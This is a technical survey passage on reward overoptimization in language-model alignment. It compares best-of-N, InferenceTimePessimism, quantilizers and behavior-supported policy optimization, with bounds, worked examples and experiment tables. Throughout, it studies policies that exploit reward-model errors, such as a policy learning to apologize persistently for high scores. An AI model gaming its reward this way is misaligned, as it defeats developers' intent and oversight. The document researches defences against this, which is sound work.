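In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask how well any method can do if it only draws responses from the reference policy and scores them with an imperfect reward model. They consider one prompt at a time and measure the reward model's error by ε, its root mean squared error on responses from the reference policy. The method can see the reward model's score for each response and the response's probability under the reference policy.

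They prove that, when C is at least 16, no such method can guarantee a shortfall below ¼ · √(C · ε²) against every comparator with a coverage coefficient of at most C. More computation does not help, because the limit comes from uncertainty about the true reward that remains given the fitted reward.

For example, suppose the reference policy's responses fall into 100 equally likely groups. The fitted reward is the same for every response, but the true reward is 0.5 higher in one group. The mean squared error is then 0.01 · 0.25 = 0.0025, so ε = 0.05. A comparator that answers only from the better group has a coverage coefficient of 100 and gains the full 0.5. The sampling method cannot identify that group, and it must choose at least one group no more than 1% of the time. If that is the better group, the shortfall is at least 0.495, almost √(100 · 0.0025) = 0.5.

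The error bound for chi-squared divergence has the same form, √(C · MSE), so the limit shows that a method with a guarantee of this order is optimal up to a constant factor.

### Where best-of-N falls short

For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues prove that, once N exceeds a multiple of C · ln(R/ε), the shortfall is at most of order

R · C · ln(R/ε)/N + √(N · ε²),

where rewards lie between 0 and R. The first term is the risk that the draws contain nothing as good as the comparator's responses, and it falls as N grows. The second is the cost of overoptimization, which grows with N. The best N balances the two and gives a shortfall of order (R · C · ε² · ln(R/ε))^(1/3).

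Apart from the logarithm, this falls as ε^(2/3), while the limit for all methods falls as ε. The table compares them for C = 16 and R = 1, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| ε | Limit for any method | Best-of-N at its best N | Best N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 137 |
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.025 | 635 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0054 | 2,947 |

Cutting the reward model's error by a factor of 10 lowers the limit by a factor of 10 but lowers the best-of-N bound by a factor of only 4.6.

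They also prove that best-of-N cannot avoid this slower rate in the worst case. For every N, there is a problem where the shortfall is at least of order ε^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, even though the comparator's coverage coefficient is a constant. Because the problem may depend on N, the theorem rules out a good general rule for setting N from C and ε, but it leaves open the possibility of finding a good N for a particular task by checking true quality.

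A comparator can have a small average density ratio and still have very high ratios on a few responses. Suppose the comparator gives 1% of its probability to a response with a reference probability of 0.001% and otherwise follows the reference policy. Its coverage coefficient is only about 11, but its maximum density ratio is 1,000. Best-of-N needs about 1,000 draws to return that response as often, and this many draws also expose it to errors on other rare responses.

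Best-of-N does much better against comparators with a small maximum density ratio, C_max. An N of about C_max · ln(R/ε) gives a shortfall of order √(C_max · ε²), up to a logarithmic factor. When every answer is either right or wrong, the natural comparator is the reference policy restricted to right answers. Its density ratio is the same for every right answer, so C and C_max are equal and best-of-N is close to optimal. For a model that answers correctly 10% of the time, C and C_max are both 10.

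### InferenceTimePessimism

In best-of-N, N sets both the amount of computation and the strength of optimization. Huang and colleagues separate the two in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which samples from the optimal policy for a penalty of β times half the chi-squared divergence. As shown in the discussion of χPO, that policy has the density ratio

w(y) = max{0, (r̂(y) − c)/β},

with a threshold c that makes the probabilities sum to one. The algorithm approximates it in four steps:

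1. Draw N responses from the reference policy and score them with the reward model.
2. Find the value of c for which the average of w over these responses is 1. After sorting the rewards, this takes a single pass through the list.
3. Draw N more responses and go through them in order. Accept each with probability w(y) divided by (R − c)/β, the largest value w could take.
4. Return the first response accepted. If none is, return one further draw.

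Suppose step 1 yields five responses with the fitted rewards below, and take β = 0.2 and R = 1. The threshold is then c = 0.375. The last column gives how often the algorithm would return each response if these five were the only ones possible and were equally likely.

| Fitted reward | Density ratio w | Chance of acceptance | Share of final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.125 | 4% | 2.5% |
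| 0.5 | 0.625 | 20% | 12.5% |
| 0.7 | 1.625 | 52% | 32.5% |
| 0.9 | 2.625 | 84% | 52.5% |

Best-of-N would almost always return the last response if N were large. InferenceTimePessimism returns it about half the time at this β, no matter how many draws are available. A smaller β makes InferenceTimePessimism greedier, and it would return only the top response if β were 0.04 or lower.

As with χPO, the density ratio cannot exceed 1 + R/β, so β sets the cap regardless of N. The cap also keeps the number of draws small, at R/β times a logarithmic factor. Sampling from the KL-regularized optimum by the same method can take on the order of exp(R/β) draws, which is about 485 million for R = 1 and β = 0.05.

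The guarantee resembles the one for χPO. With enough draws, the shortfall is at most of order

√(C · ε²) + β · C + ε²/β.

Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal and matches, up to a constant, the limit for any sampling method. The algorithm then needs about √C · R/ε draws, ignoring logarithms. For C = 16 and ε = 0.001, that is 4,000 draws, compared with 635 for best-of-N at its best N. Some extra computation is unavoidable, since any method that reaches the limit provably needs at least about 1/ε draws.

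For a fixed β, the bound does not get worse as N grows, a property called scaling-monotonicity. Performance can still fall as N grows, because it can start above the guaranteed level and decline towards it. As with χPO, the best β depends on unknown quantities, here C and ε.

### Experiments on mathematics and multiple-choice questions

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K (school mathematics), the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU (multiple choice) and MATH (competition problems). They used base models such as Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3-3B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-Mini, and four reward models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. For each prompt they generated about 20,000 responses and resampled from them.

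With OASST, the smallest reward model, the accuracy of best-of-N on GSM8K rose and then fell as N grew, while the fitted reward of its responses kept rising. The accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism rose and then levelled off. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to Phi-3-Mini's own responses. Both methods used N = 8,192, and InferenceTimePessimism used the best β.

| Task | Method | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | Armo-RM |
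|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | InferenceTimePessimism | 0.9 ± 0.9 | 5.6 ± 0.9 | 12.0 ± 0.9 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |
| GSM8K | Best-of-N | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 13.1 ± 1.0 |
| MMLU | InferenceTimePessimism | −0.7 ± 4.8 | 14.3 ± 5.2 | 24.5 ± 5.6 | 21.1 ± 5.6 |
| MMLU | Best-of-N | −5.6 ± 5.5 | 7.6 ± 6.1 | 25.4 ± 6.1 | 16.2 ± 6.4 |
| MATH | InferenceTimePessimism | 3.4 ± 3.8 | 18.4 ± 4.0 | 41.5 ± 4.3 | 26.7 ± 4.0 |
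| MATH | Best-of-N | 3.3 ± 4.0 | 15.4 ± 4.3 | 41.7 ± 4.4 | 21.7 ± 4.2 |

InferenceTimePessimism has the higher average in eight of the twelve comparisons, but only the difference on GSM8K with OASST is clearly larger than the margins of error. Best-of-N leads in the other four, each time by less than one point.

The comparison also favors InferenceTimePessimism, because Huang and colleagues tuned β but fixed N at a large value. It shows that the algorithm avoids the losses from excessive sampling, but not that it beats a well-tuned best-of-N. A difference would be hard to detect on these tasks anyway, because their answers are either right or wrong, and the theory predicts that best-of-N is nearly optimal for such tasks. Huang and colleagues expect a larger gap on tasks with finer grading, such as checking whole proofs, but left those for future work.

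### Softened best-of-N

A simpler change to best-of-N is to pick one of the N draws at random, with probability proportional to exp(r̂/β). As β approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-N. As N grows with β fixed, it approaches the KL-regularized optimum.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most the logarithm of

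N / (1 + (N − 1) · exp(−R/β)).

This expression also caps the density ratio. With N = 1,000 and R = 1, the cap is 957 at β = 0.1 and 7.3 at β = 0.5, so a little softening hardly lowers it. For large N the cap approaches exp(R/β), and softened best-of-N then has the same weakness as any KL penalty with a small β.

They also bound the shortfall relative to the best possible policy. For ordinary best-of-N the bound is

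e_max · (√C₁ + √C₂) + R · √(2 · ln(1 + (C₁ − 1)/N)).

Here e_max is the fitted reward's largest error on any response. C₁ is one divided by the reference probability of the responses with the highest fitted reward, and C₂ is the same quantity for the true reward. This bound falls as N grows, while the bound in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* rises. The two are compatible because they use different measures of reward error. The largest error already covers every response best-of-N could select, so drawing more responses cannot increase it.

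This guarantee is weak when rare responses have large errors. With an error of 1 on the one-in-a-million response, C₁ is a million and the bound exceeds 1,000, although rewards range only from 0 to 1. For very large N, best-of-N maximizes the fitted reward, so its shortfall is at most 2 · e_max, without any coverage factors.

The bound for softened best-of-N replaces the square of e_max with β · ln E_ref[exp(e²/β)], where e is the error on each response. It also adds a bias of β · ln C₂. A larger β reduces the error term and increases the bias, so some softening can give a better bound when the reward model is poor. But in the one-in-a-million example with β = 0.1, the bound is still above 46.

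In an experiment, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model answered prompts from a safety dataset, and another language model judged the true quality of its answers. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large N, and softening reduced the decline.

### Adapting the penalty to each prompt

InferenceTimePessimism can also be too cautious when the reward model is reliable. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, therefore choose a different divergence for each prompt from a family that runs from KL to chi-squared. They look at how fitted rewards are distributed near the top of the scale. If many responses score close to the maximum, which they call a heavy tail, the method moves towards chi-squared. If such scores are very rare, it moves towards KL, which favors the top responses more strongly. (In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, heavy tails meant something different, namely rare but very large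 errors.)

They tested the method with up to 1,024 draws on the same three benchmarks and on AlpacaFarm, a simulation of human preferences. Best-of-N and its softened version overoptimized, and their true rewards eventually declined. InferenceTimePessimism levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached higher true rewards than InferenceTimePessimism and did not decline later.

The early levelling off may not be entirely due to chi-squared regularization. Hsu and colleagues define the chi-squared policy with weights proportional to the fitted reward and omit the threshold c. In the five-response example, their formula returns the top response 33% of the time at every β, while the true chi-squared optimum can return it every time. If their experiments used the same formula, it made InferenceTimePessimism more cautious than necessary.

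The adaptive rule also depends only on fitted scores, so two reward models with the same scores get the same penalty, even if the high scores are correct in one and wrong in the other. Hsu and colleagues warn that the tail estimate can be noisy with fewer than 50 draws.

### Judging responses by win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026) question the earlier conclusion that best-of-N is suboptimal in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They point out that in the experiments of *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, which Block also worked on, a well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than the chi-squared method, either in quality or in the number of draws needed.

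They replace average reward with win rate, the probability that a response from the policy is truly better than a fresh response from the reference policy, counting ties as half. They measure the reward model by its pairwise error ε_pw, roughly the probability that it ranks two reference responses in the wrong order. Neither measure depends on the scale of the reward, which suits comparison data because it records only which response people prefer.

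If a policy's density ratio is at most M, its win rate under the fitted reward differs from its true win rate by at most M · ε_pw, by the same argument as for quantilizers. A cap of M also prevents the policy from matching comparators that need higher ratios. They measure this loss by

E_ref[max{0, w_c − M}],

where w_c is the comparator's density ratio. This is the part of the comparator's probability that lies above the cap. They prove that every sampling method has a worst-case shortfall of at least the order of the smallest possible sum of these two terms. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves this up to a logarithmic factor.

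Best-of-N still overoptimizes when N is too large. Sriraman and Block's remedy uses the comparator's loss above as a penalty, replacing w_c with the trained policy's density ratio. The optimal policy is then the reference policy restricted to the top 1/M of responses by fitted reward, which is Taylor's quantilizer with q = 1/M. In practice, the method draws N responses and picks one at random from the top N/M. Drawing more responses makes the approximation more accurate without raising the cap on the density ratio. The developer still has to choose M, so Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice where tuning N is acceptable.

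They also prove that the chi-squared method's win-rate shortfall can be any number of times larger than the quantilizer's, even with the best β. The chi-squared policy depends on how far apart the fitted rewards are, while a quantilizer and best-of-N use only their order. For example, squaring every fitted reward changes the chi-squared policy but not the other two.

These results do not show that quantilizers or best-of-N are better in general. A policy that gives a disastrous response 1% of the time loses at most one percentage point of win rate, however harmful that response is. Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small shortfall in average reward. The bound also requires a very accurate reward model. If the model misorders one pair in five, M · ε_pw reaches 1 at M = 5, and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

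All of these caps depend only on fitted rewards and reference probabilities, so they restrict a high-scoring response equally whether or not the reward model is reliable on it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes using features from a pretrained model to detect unfamiliar responses and lowering their fitted rewards, so that best-of-N can choose by the reduced scores. The paper argues that this method, unlike a limit on the distribution, can benefit when the reward model's errors are less severe than the worst case.

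## Restricting a policy to behaviour the reward data support

A cap on the density ratio limits any large change in how often a policy produces a behaviour, even when the data cover that behaviour well. A support constraint instead lets the policy produce any behaviour that occurs in the data, at any frequency, and forbids all other behaviour.

Suppose a machine has 20 two-way switches, each with one right setting, and the reward is the number of switches set correctly. The data come from an operator who set every switch at random. In 1,000 records, each setting of each switch occurs about 500 times, so the right settings are clear from the data. But the operator gets all 20 right only about once in a million attempts, so a policy that always gets them right has a density ratio of about a million and a KL divergence of 13.9. The best policy sets 83% of the switches correctly under a KL budget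 of 4.6, and 79% under a density-ratio cap of 100. A support constraint on each switch allows the perfect policy, because every setting it uses is common in the data.

### Origins in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed log of states, actions and rewards, so the agent cannot try new actions. Many methods estimate the value of each action in each state, which is the total future reward expected after taking it. They update each estimate using their estimate for the next action. If that next action never occurs in the log, no observation corrects its value, and an overestimate spreads back to earlier steps. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls this extrapolation error and proposes Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), which avoids unseen actions by choosing among actions sampled from a generative model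 of the log. In the tests of *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), however, existing offline methods did not outperform the policy that produced the log.

*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar et al., 2019) argues that BCQ stays too close to the action frequencies in the data. If the policy that generated the data acts almost at random, a policy held close to it must also act almost at random, even when the data contain enough information to learn a good one. The paper's method, BEAR, aims for the best policy that takes an action in a state only if the data policy takes it there with probability at least ε.

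A lower ε admits better policies but also lets the agent reach states that are rare in the log. In their error bound, this second effect appears as a factor of at most

1 + γ(1 − ε) / ((1 − γ) · f(ε)),

relative to staying with the data policy. Here γ is the discount on later rewards, and f(ε) is the share of the data that comes from the rarest state the agent can reach through permitted actions. With γ = 0.99 and a small ε, the factor is nearly 10,000 if that state makes up 1% of the data, and nearly a million if it makes up 0.01%. The guarantee for a support constraint therefore still depends on how thin the data are.

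In simulated robot tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning often did well on logs of random behaviour, where every action is in the data, but failed on expert logs. More expert data did not help, which fits the theory that actions missing from the data cause the failures. BEAR learned from random, mediocre and expert logs. When Kumar and colleagues replaced its constraint with a KL constraint, it still performed well in some cases, such as on expert data, but did worse on mediocre data. BEAR only approximates a support constraint, by comparing small samples of actions from the policy and the log. Its performance also sometimes declined in long runs.

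*Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimates each action's probability under the data and uses that estimate directly to constrain the policy. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a fixed penalty to actions below a probability floor and no penalty to those above it.

An exact support constraint also changes the formula for the optimal policy. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) describes an earlier method whose optimal policy is proportional to exp(r̂/β) on every supported action, without the reference probability used in the KL-regularized formula. In the three-response example with β = 1, the KL-regularized policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, while the support-constrained policy gives them 0.09, 0.18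 and 0.73. C gets this high probability although it makes up only 10% of the data, because the support-constrained formula ignores how often a supported response appears.

### Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models. Its method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), treats each token as an action and the prompt plus the text so far as the state. Let μ(a|s) be the probability that token a follows text s in the data used to train the reward model. A token is supported if μ(a|s) is above zero, and a response is supported if all its tokens are. Support is defined by the reward data rather than the reference policy, so the rule still makes sense when the two differ.

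BSPO changes how training estimates the value of a token. Normally this value is the reward to expect if the current policy writes the rest of the response. BSPO keeps that rule for supported tokens but gives every unsupported token a fixed value, Q_min, at or below the lowest possible total reward:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)] if μ(a|s) > 0, and Q(s, a) = Q_min otherwise,

where s′ is the text after adding a, and a′ is the current policy's next token.

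In a small example, γ = 1 and Q_min = −15. A response starts with W or X. W leads to a reward of 0.5. After X, the policy generates Y 80% of the time, for a reward of 0.6, and Z 20% of the time. Z is unsupported, and the reward model wrongly scores it at 5. After each round of value estimates, the policy switches to the highest-value token at every point.

| Token | Ordinary value | BSPO, first round | BSPO, second round |
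|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X | 1.48 | −2.52 | 0.6 |
| Y, after X | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Z, after X | 5 | −15 | −15 |

Ordinary training settles on X followed by Z. BSPO initially gives X a low value because the policy might follow it with Z. The first update therefore makes the policy choose W, and also makes it follow X with Y instead of Z. In the second round, X has its correct value, and the policy settles on X followed by Y, the best of the supported responses.

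Dai and colleagues prove that this happens in general:

1. Repeating the value rule converges to a single set of values, because each repetition shrinks any difference between two sets of estimates by at least a factor of γ, which the theorem takes to be below 1.
2. Unsupported tokens end up at Q_min. Supported ones lie between Q_min and their ordinary value, as X does in the first round.
3. A policy that always chooses the highest-valued token therefore uses only supported tokens.
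4. For such a policy, every supported token has exactly its ordinary value, so the policy improves until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens.

A similar result exists in offline reinforcement learning. In *Supported Trust Region Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove that their method converges to the best policy within the support of the data if its estimates contain no error. With estimation error, they prove the weaker guarantee of safe improvement at each step.

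The proof of the BSPO theorem has a gap in its last step, which assumes that the policy has a nonzero chance of producing every possible text. A policy that always picks the highest-valued token produces only one response to each prompt. Its score can therefore stay the same for several rounds before rising, so the policy need not strictly improve in every round.

More importantly, "best" here means best under the fitted reward. The proof would still hold if tokens were permitted or forbidden at random, provided at least one was permitted at every point. Experiments are needed to determine whether the reward model is reliable in the permitted region.

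### What counts as zero probability

The literal definition of support is far too strict for text. A preference dataset typically has two responses per prompt, so after the first few words, at most one continuation appears in the data. An exact support constraint would allow little besides copying those responses. A neural network trained on them can generalize, but it never gives a token exactly zero probability, so its support includes every possible response.

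In BSPO, Dai and colleagues count a token as unsupported if their ScoreLM model gives it a probability of 0.0001 or less. ScoreLM has two outputs, one for the reward and one for the next token. It trains on the usual preference loss plus 0.01 times a next-token prediction loss on the same data, and it predicts preferences about as well as an ordinary reward model.

The experiments tested thresholds from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷. Thresholds of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ prevented overoptimization, while the policy improved more slowly at both extremes. Varying Q_min between −10 and −25 made little difference. The threshold applies to each token, so longer responses are more likely to contain a token that falls below it. If 0.1% of the tokens in ordinary text fell below the threshold, 18% of ordinary 200-token responses would count as unsupported, and if 1% did, 87% would.

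The training code also weakens the rule that the theorem describes. BSPO uses PPO, which reinforces a token according to its advantage, an estimate of how much better than expected the response turned out after that token. A parameter λ shifts this estimate from relying on the value estimate just after the token (λ = 0, as in the theorem) to relying on the reward the response actually received (λ = 1). With γ = 1, the low value after an unsupported token counts with weight 1 − λ, so the penalty on that token applies in full at λ = 0 and cancels out at λ = 1. At the common setting of λ = 0.95, a value of −15 directly lowers the token's advantage by only 0.75.

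The published BSPO algorithm keeps a KL penalty alongside the support rule, and the list of its settings does not include the penalty's weight. The experiments therefore may not show the effect of the support rule alone.

Later work on robot control replaces the hard boundary with a gradual penalty. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies no penalty to an action's value when the action's probability is above a threshold, and increases the penalty linearly as the probability falls below it. An action just under the threshold is penalised only slightly, so errors in estimating its probability matter less.

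### Experiments

Dai and colleagues first tested whether support predicts the reward model's accuracy. They collected responses that a policy produced during PPO training and paired each with the starting model's response to the same prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model served as the gold reward model. The table shows how often the smaller proxy model ranked the two responses in the same order as the gold model.

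| Training run | Supported responses | Unsupported responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.91% | 58.10% |
| 2 | 71.56% | 62.25% |
| 3 | 74.81% | 59.01% |

Guessing would give 50%. The gap appears in all three runs but is largest in the first, which the main text reports. The proxy does about as well on supported responses as on its test set.

These averages do not show that unsupported tokens cause the errors. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, and later responses come from a policy that has been optimized more against the proxy's mistakes. PPO's responses also approached the maximum length, and a longer response has more chances to include a rare token. Comparing supported and unsupported responses of equal length from the same stage of training would separate these explanations.

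For the main experiment, the gold model labelled 30,000 comparisons, which Dai and colleagues used to train proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. They then trained Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model, against each proxy, and compared BSPO with five baselines:

- PPO without a KL penalty
- PPO with a KL penalty
- constrained PPO, which tries to hold the proxy reward at a level found safe in earlier runs
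- an ensemble of four reward models that lowers the reward where they disagree
- an ensemble of four reward models that uses the lowest of their scores

BSPO reached the highest gold reward with all three proxies, and its gold reward kept rising, while most baselines overoptimized. The number of unsupported tokens per response stayed low under BSPO and rose sharply in the runs that overoptimized. BSPO also kept improving at KL distances beyond those where the KL-penalized runs had begun to lose gold reward. A large KL divergence is therefore not harmful in itself, as the switch example also suggests.

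A further experiment repeated part of the comparison with a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the UltraFeedback preference data, and used GPT-4o as the judge instead of the gold model. The table gives win rates against the starting model.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

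Only BSPO improved between the two checkpoints, but this comparison has no run with a KL penalty, the safeguard BSPO is meant to improve on. In a separate comparison, BSPO won 74% of the time against DPO and 70% against DPO with a supervised term. Dai and colleagues attribute much of this lead to the general advantage of online training, which lets a policy explore new responses.

### An independent test

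Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found no public code for BSPO, so they wrote their own version to compare with a new method. They tried thresholds of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ and kept the best for each dataset. The main baseline was a version of GRPO with a KL penalty. GRPO scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. The table gives win rates against reference responses, as judged by a gold model.

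| Task | Policy | Before training | GRPO with KL penalty | BSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0 ± 5.4% | 40.4 ± 1.2% |
| Summarization | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9 ± 3.1% | 78.3 ± 0.7% |
| Summarization | Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6 ± 6.5% | 50.0% |
| Summarization | Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9 ± 2.3% | 63.1% |
| AlpacaFarm | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9 ± 5.1% | 31.3% |
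| AlpacaFarm | Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3 ± 4.0% | 43.8% |

BSPO clearly beats KL-penalized GRPO with the two smaller summarization models and loses with the two larger ones. On AlpacaFarm, which covers general instructions, its small lead is within the noise, and both methods end below the model they started from. Dai and colleagues reported steady improvement under BSPO on AlpacaFarm, but they used a different policy and reward model.

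The last four BSPO results each come from one training run, and researchers testing their own method have less reason to perfect a competing one. The pattern still makes sense, because GRPO ended far above its starting point with the larger summarization models. There may have been little overoptimization to prevent, and the restriction may have held BSPO back. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns in general that restricted regions can become too conservative.

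The method that Ono and colleagues propose did best in five of the six settings, and BSPO had the highest win rate in the other, summarization with Qwen2.5 1.5B. Ono and colleagues' method, which does not use support, reduces a response's influence on training if a small change to the reward model's last layer would switch the response between better and worse than average.

### Errors inside the support

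A support constraint protects against reward errors only outside the support. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that BSPO assumes a well-trained reward model. In their measurements, the proxy reward model was wrong on about one in four pairs with a supported response, and BSPO does nothing to stop the policy from learning to exploit those errors.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes such a case. A reward model had learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies, so the policy apologized persistently and training collapsed. If one labelled response in 1,000 began with "Sorry", that token would have a probability of about 0.001 in the first position. This is ten times the BSPO threshold, so the policy could begin every response with "Sorry" and a support constraint would not penalize it. A chi-squared penalty would be large, because the density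 ratio would be 1,000.

Ackermann and colleagues assume that the network's best fit depends on how often each response occurs in the data. If so, even unlimited data would not make the fitted reward safe throughout the support. Within the support, a support constraint does not limit how far the policy's response frequencies can move from those in the data.

Checking each part of a choice separately can also miss harmful combinations. In the switch example, the best policy can be found from the data only because the reward is a sum of separate contributions from each switch. If one combination of settings destroyed the machine, it would almost certainly be missing from the data, because the 1,000 records cover at most 0.1% of the roughly one million combinations. Each of its settings would still occur about 500 times, so a check on each switch would allow it. BSPO judges each token in the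 context of the text before it, so it can catch a word that is odd in its place. But a response can contradict itself or flatter the user throughout while every word remains a plausible continuation of the text before it.

The token check also allows the policy to produce responses for which the data are extremely sparse. A 200-token response passes if each token has a probability just above 0.0001, which puts the probability of the whole response near 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. The bound that Kumar and colleagues prove would then be useless, because f(ε) would be at most about 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. BSPO's theorem avoids this problem only because it measures success by the fitted reward and so contains no term for the reward model's error.

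With little data, a support-constrained learner can choose badly even among four actions. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, one misjudged comparison can make a₁ and a₂ look best. The support constraint permits both because they are common in the data, and the learner then loses at least 0.9 compared with a₃, which is also supported.

### Good behaviour outside the support

The reward may also be accurate for behaviour that is missing from the data. *Beyond Penalization* (2026), on offline reinforcement learning, therefore divides unsupported actions into beneficial and detrimental ones and suppresses only the detrimental ones. It generated actions in 10,000 states and found that the actions it classed as beneficial had clearly higher estimated values than the others. But these estimates come from the learned value function, which is least reliable for unsupported actions, so the comparison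 cannot show that the actions are good. Testing the actions could show this, but offline methods exist for situations where testing is too expensive or dangerous. For a language model, people can at least read and label some of the new responses before training rewards them.

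## What the constraints cost in attainable reward

A constraint that blocks harmful responses also blocks some good ones. The amount of reward lost depends on how the learned reward is distributed over the reference policy's responses.

### Normally distributed rewards

Suppose the learned reward is normally distributed under π_ref, and let z be a response's reward in standard deviations above the mean. This assumption is realistic for at least one reward model, the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Kwa and colleagues used it to score 16,000 short texts from a Llama chat model, and the scores were roughly normal, with a slightly longer tail at the low end. Suppose also that every policy has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from π_ref.

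- The KL optimum multiplies each response's probability by exp(λz), up to a constant. This moves the whole bell curve up by λ without changing its width. The KL divergence of such a shift is λ²/2, so λ = √(2 · 4.6) = 3.03. The coverage coefficient is exp(λ²) = 100² = 10,000.
- The best policy with a density ratio of at most 100 samples from the top 1% of responses, which are those with z above 2.33. Their average is φ(2.33)/0.01 = 2.67, where φ is the standard normal density. The coverage coefficient is 100.
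- The chi-squared optimum, which Huang and colleagues use for sampling, has the density ratio (z − c)/b above a threshold c and zero below it. If T(c) is the share of reference responses above c, the ratios average 1 when b = φ(c) − c · T(c). Integrating by parts gives an average reward of T(c)/b. A KL of 4.6 corresponds to c ≈ 2.18, where T(c) = 0.0146 and b = 0.0051, so the gain is 2.83.

The table also includes best-of-N with N = 270, which has the same KL. The last column gives the share of responses that score more than 5 standard deviations above the reference policy's mean. The reference policy produces such a response about once in 3.5 million attempts.

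| Policy | Gain in standard deviations | Coverage coefficient | Responses above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL optimum | 3.03 | 10,000 | 2.5% |
| Best of 270 | 2.84 | 135 | 0.008% |
| Chi-squared optimum | 2.83 | 126 | 0.017% |
| Density ratio capped at 100 | 2.67 | 100 | 0.003% |

The cap reduces the gain in learned reward by 12% and makes the bound on the reward error, which grows with the square root of the coverage coefficient, ten times smaller. The chi-squared optimum reduces the gain by 7% and makes the bound nine times smaller. One in 40 of the KL optimum's responses scores above 5, but a dataset of 100,000 comparisons would most likely contain no response with a score that high.

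The ranking changes if the developer fixes the coverage coefficient instead of the KL. At a coefficient of 100, an exponential tilt gains √(ln 100) = 2.15 standard deviations, while the chi-squared optimum gains 2.75. A developer who needs that error bound therefore gets less reward with KL.

The tenfold reduction applies to the worst case. If the reward errors are also normally distributed, with standard deviation s, the largest possible average error is 3.03s under the KL optimum and 2.67s under the cap. The cap then reduces error and reward by the same 12%, so the developer gains little from it.

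### Heavier and lighter tails

For other reward distributions, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact formula. The KL optimum improves on the reference policy's average reward by

β · [KL(π‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π)].

The proof starts from the closed form, in which the log density ratio, log(π/π_ref), is r̂/β minus a constant. Its average is KL(π‖π_ref) under π and −KL(π_ref‖π) under π_ref, and subtracting the second average from the first removes the constant. For normal rewards, both divergences are λ²/2 and β is 1/λ, so the gain is λ, as above. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that gains cannot grow faster than the square root of KL when the reward's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

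The next table repeats the comparison for a uniform distribution, which has no tail, and an exponential one, which has a heavier upper tail than the normal. Gains are again measured in standard deviations, at a KL of 4.6.

| Reward distribution | KL optimum | Chi-squared optimum | Ratio capped at 100 | Coverage coefficient of the KL optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.72 | 1.72 | 1.71 | 136 |
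| Normal | 3.03 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 10,000 |
| Exponential | 6.64 | 5.18 | 4.61 | infinite |

When the reward is uniform, the cap reduces the gain by 0.3% and adds little protection, because the KL optimum's coverage coefficient is already close to 100. When the reward is exponential, the cap reduces the gain by 31%, but the mean squared error does not bound the KL optimum's error in this case.

Under still heavier tails, a KL budget does not limit the gain in average reward, so the KL column has no finite entry. Kwa and colleagues prove this by giving a total probability of c/t to responses with a reward above t. This raises the average by about c however large t is, while the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. A chi-squared budget still limits the gain if the reward has a finite variance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain in standard deviations is at most the square root of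 the chi-squared divergence, so a coverage coefficient of 100 allows a gain of at most √99 ≈ 9.9 standard deviations. The reward forgone under the chi-squared budget is then unlimited in theory, but it comes from extreme scores that a developer has little reason to trust.

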